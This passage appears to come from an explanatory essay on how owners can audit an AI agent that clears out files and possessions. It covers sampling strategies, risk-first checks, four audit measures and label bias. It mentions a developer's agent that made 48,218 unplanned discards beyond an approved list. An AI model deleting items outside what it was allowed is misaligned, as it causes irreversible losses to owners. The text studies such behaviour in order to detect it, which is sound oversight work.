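Counting how often an owner asks for something back can understate how many valued items the agent has removed, because owners ask only for what they remember. In the earlier invented example, the agent removed 800 unopened files, ten of which the owner valued. If the owner remembers only three of those ten, they will make three requests, and the agent will appear to have removed three valued files instead of ten.

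The owner can find the others only by looking at the contents of some of the discarded files, because they won't recognise a file from a name such as "rec_0412". Even then, a random sample of 80 files has a 35% chance of including none of the ten wrongly discarded ones. If the agent had wrongly discarded 28 files, the sample would still have about a 5% chance of including none of them.

Checking the riskiest files first finds many more mistakes than checking at random. Suppose that 100 of the 800 files have no other copy and came from the owner or someone close to them, and that eight of the ten valued files are among these 100. An owner who checks all 100 finds eight mistakes, compared with only one or two in a random sample of the same size. The owner should still check a few of the remaining 700 at random, in case the agent put a valued file in the wrong group.

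A useful check would count four things:

- **Unplanned discards:** things that have gone but were not on the approved list. The developer's agent would have had 48,218 of these.
- **Valued things discarded:** both as a share of all discards and as a share of everything the owner values. The second figure requires a sample of what the agent kept, because the discards alone don't show how much the owner values in total.
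- **Permanent losses:** valued things that nobody can replace or restore. Losing a spare copy of a photo should count for much less than losing the only recording of a parent's voice.
- **Rescues:** valued things that the owner took back during the holding period. If there are many, the agent's judgement is poor, even if the box has so far prevented any harm.

The agent's labels can influence the owner's answers. Someone who opens a folder called "to delete" may agree that a file is rubbish because it is in that folder. To avoid this, the agent can mix some files it kept with some it discarded and ask about each without revealing its decision. The owner should also look at a few of these files again months later, in case they have changed their mind, as some people did in the study by Khan and colleagues.

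All of this has to happen before the holding period ends. Once the bin lorry has taken the drawing, a check can only improve the agent's next clear-out.
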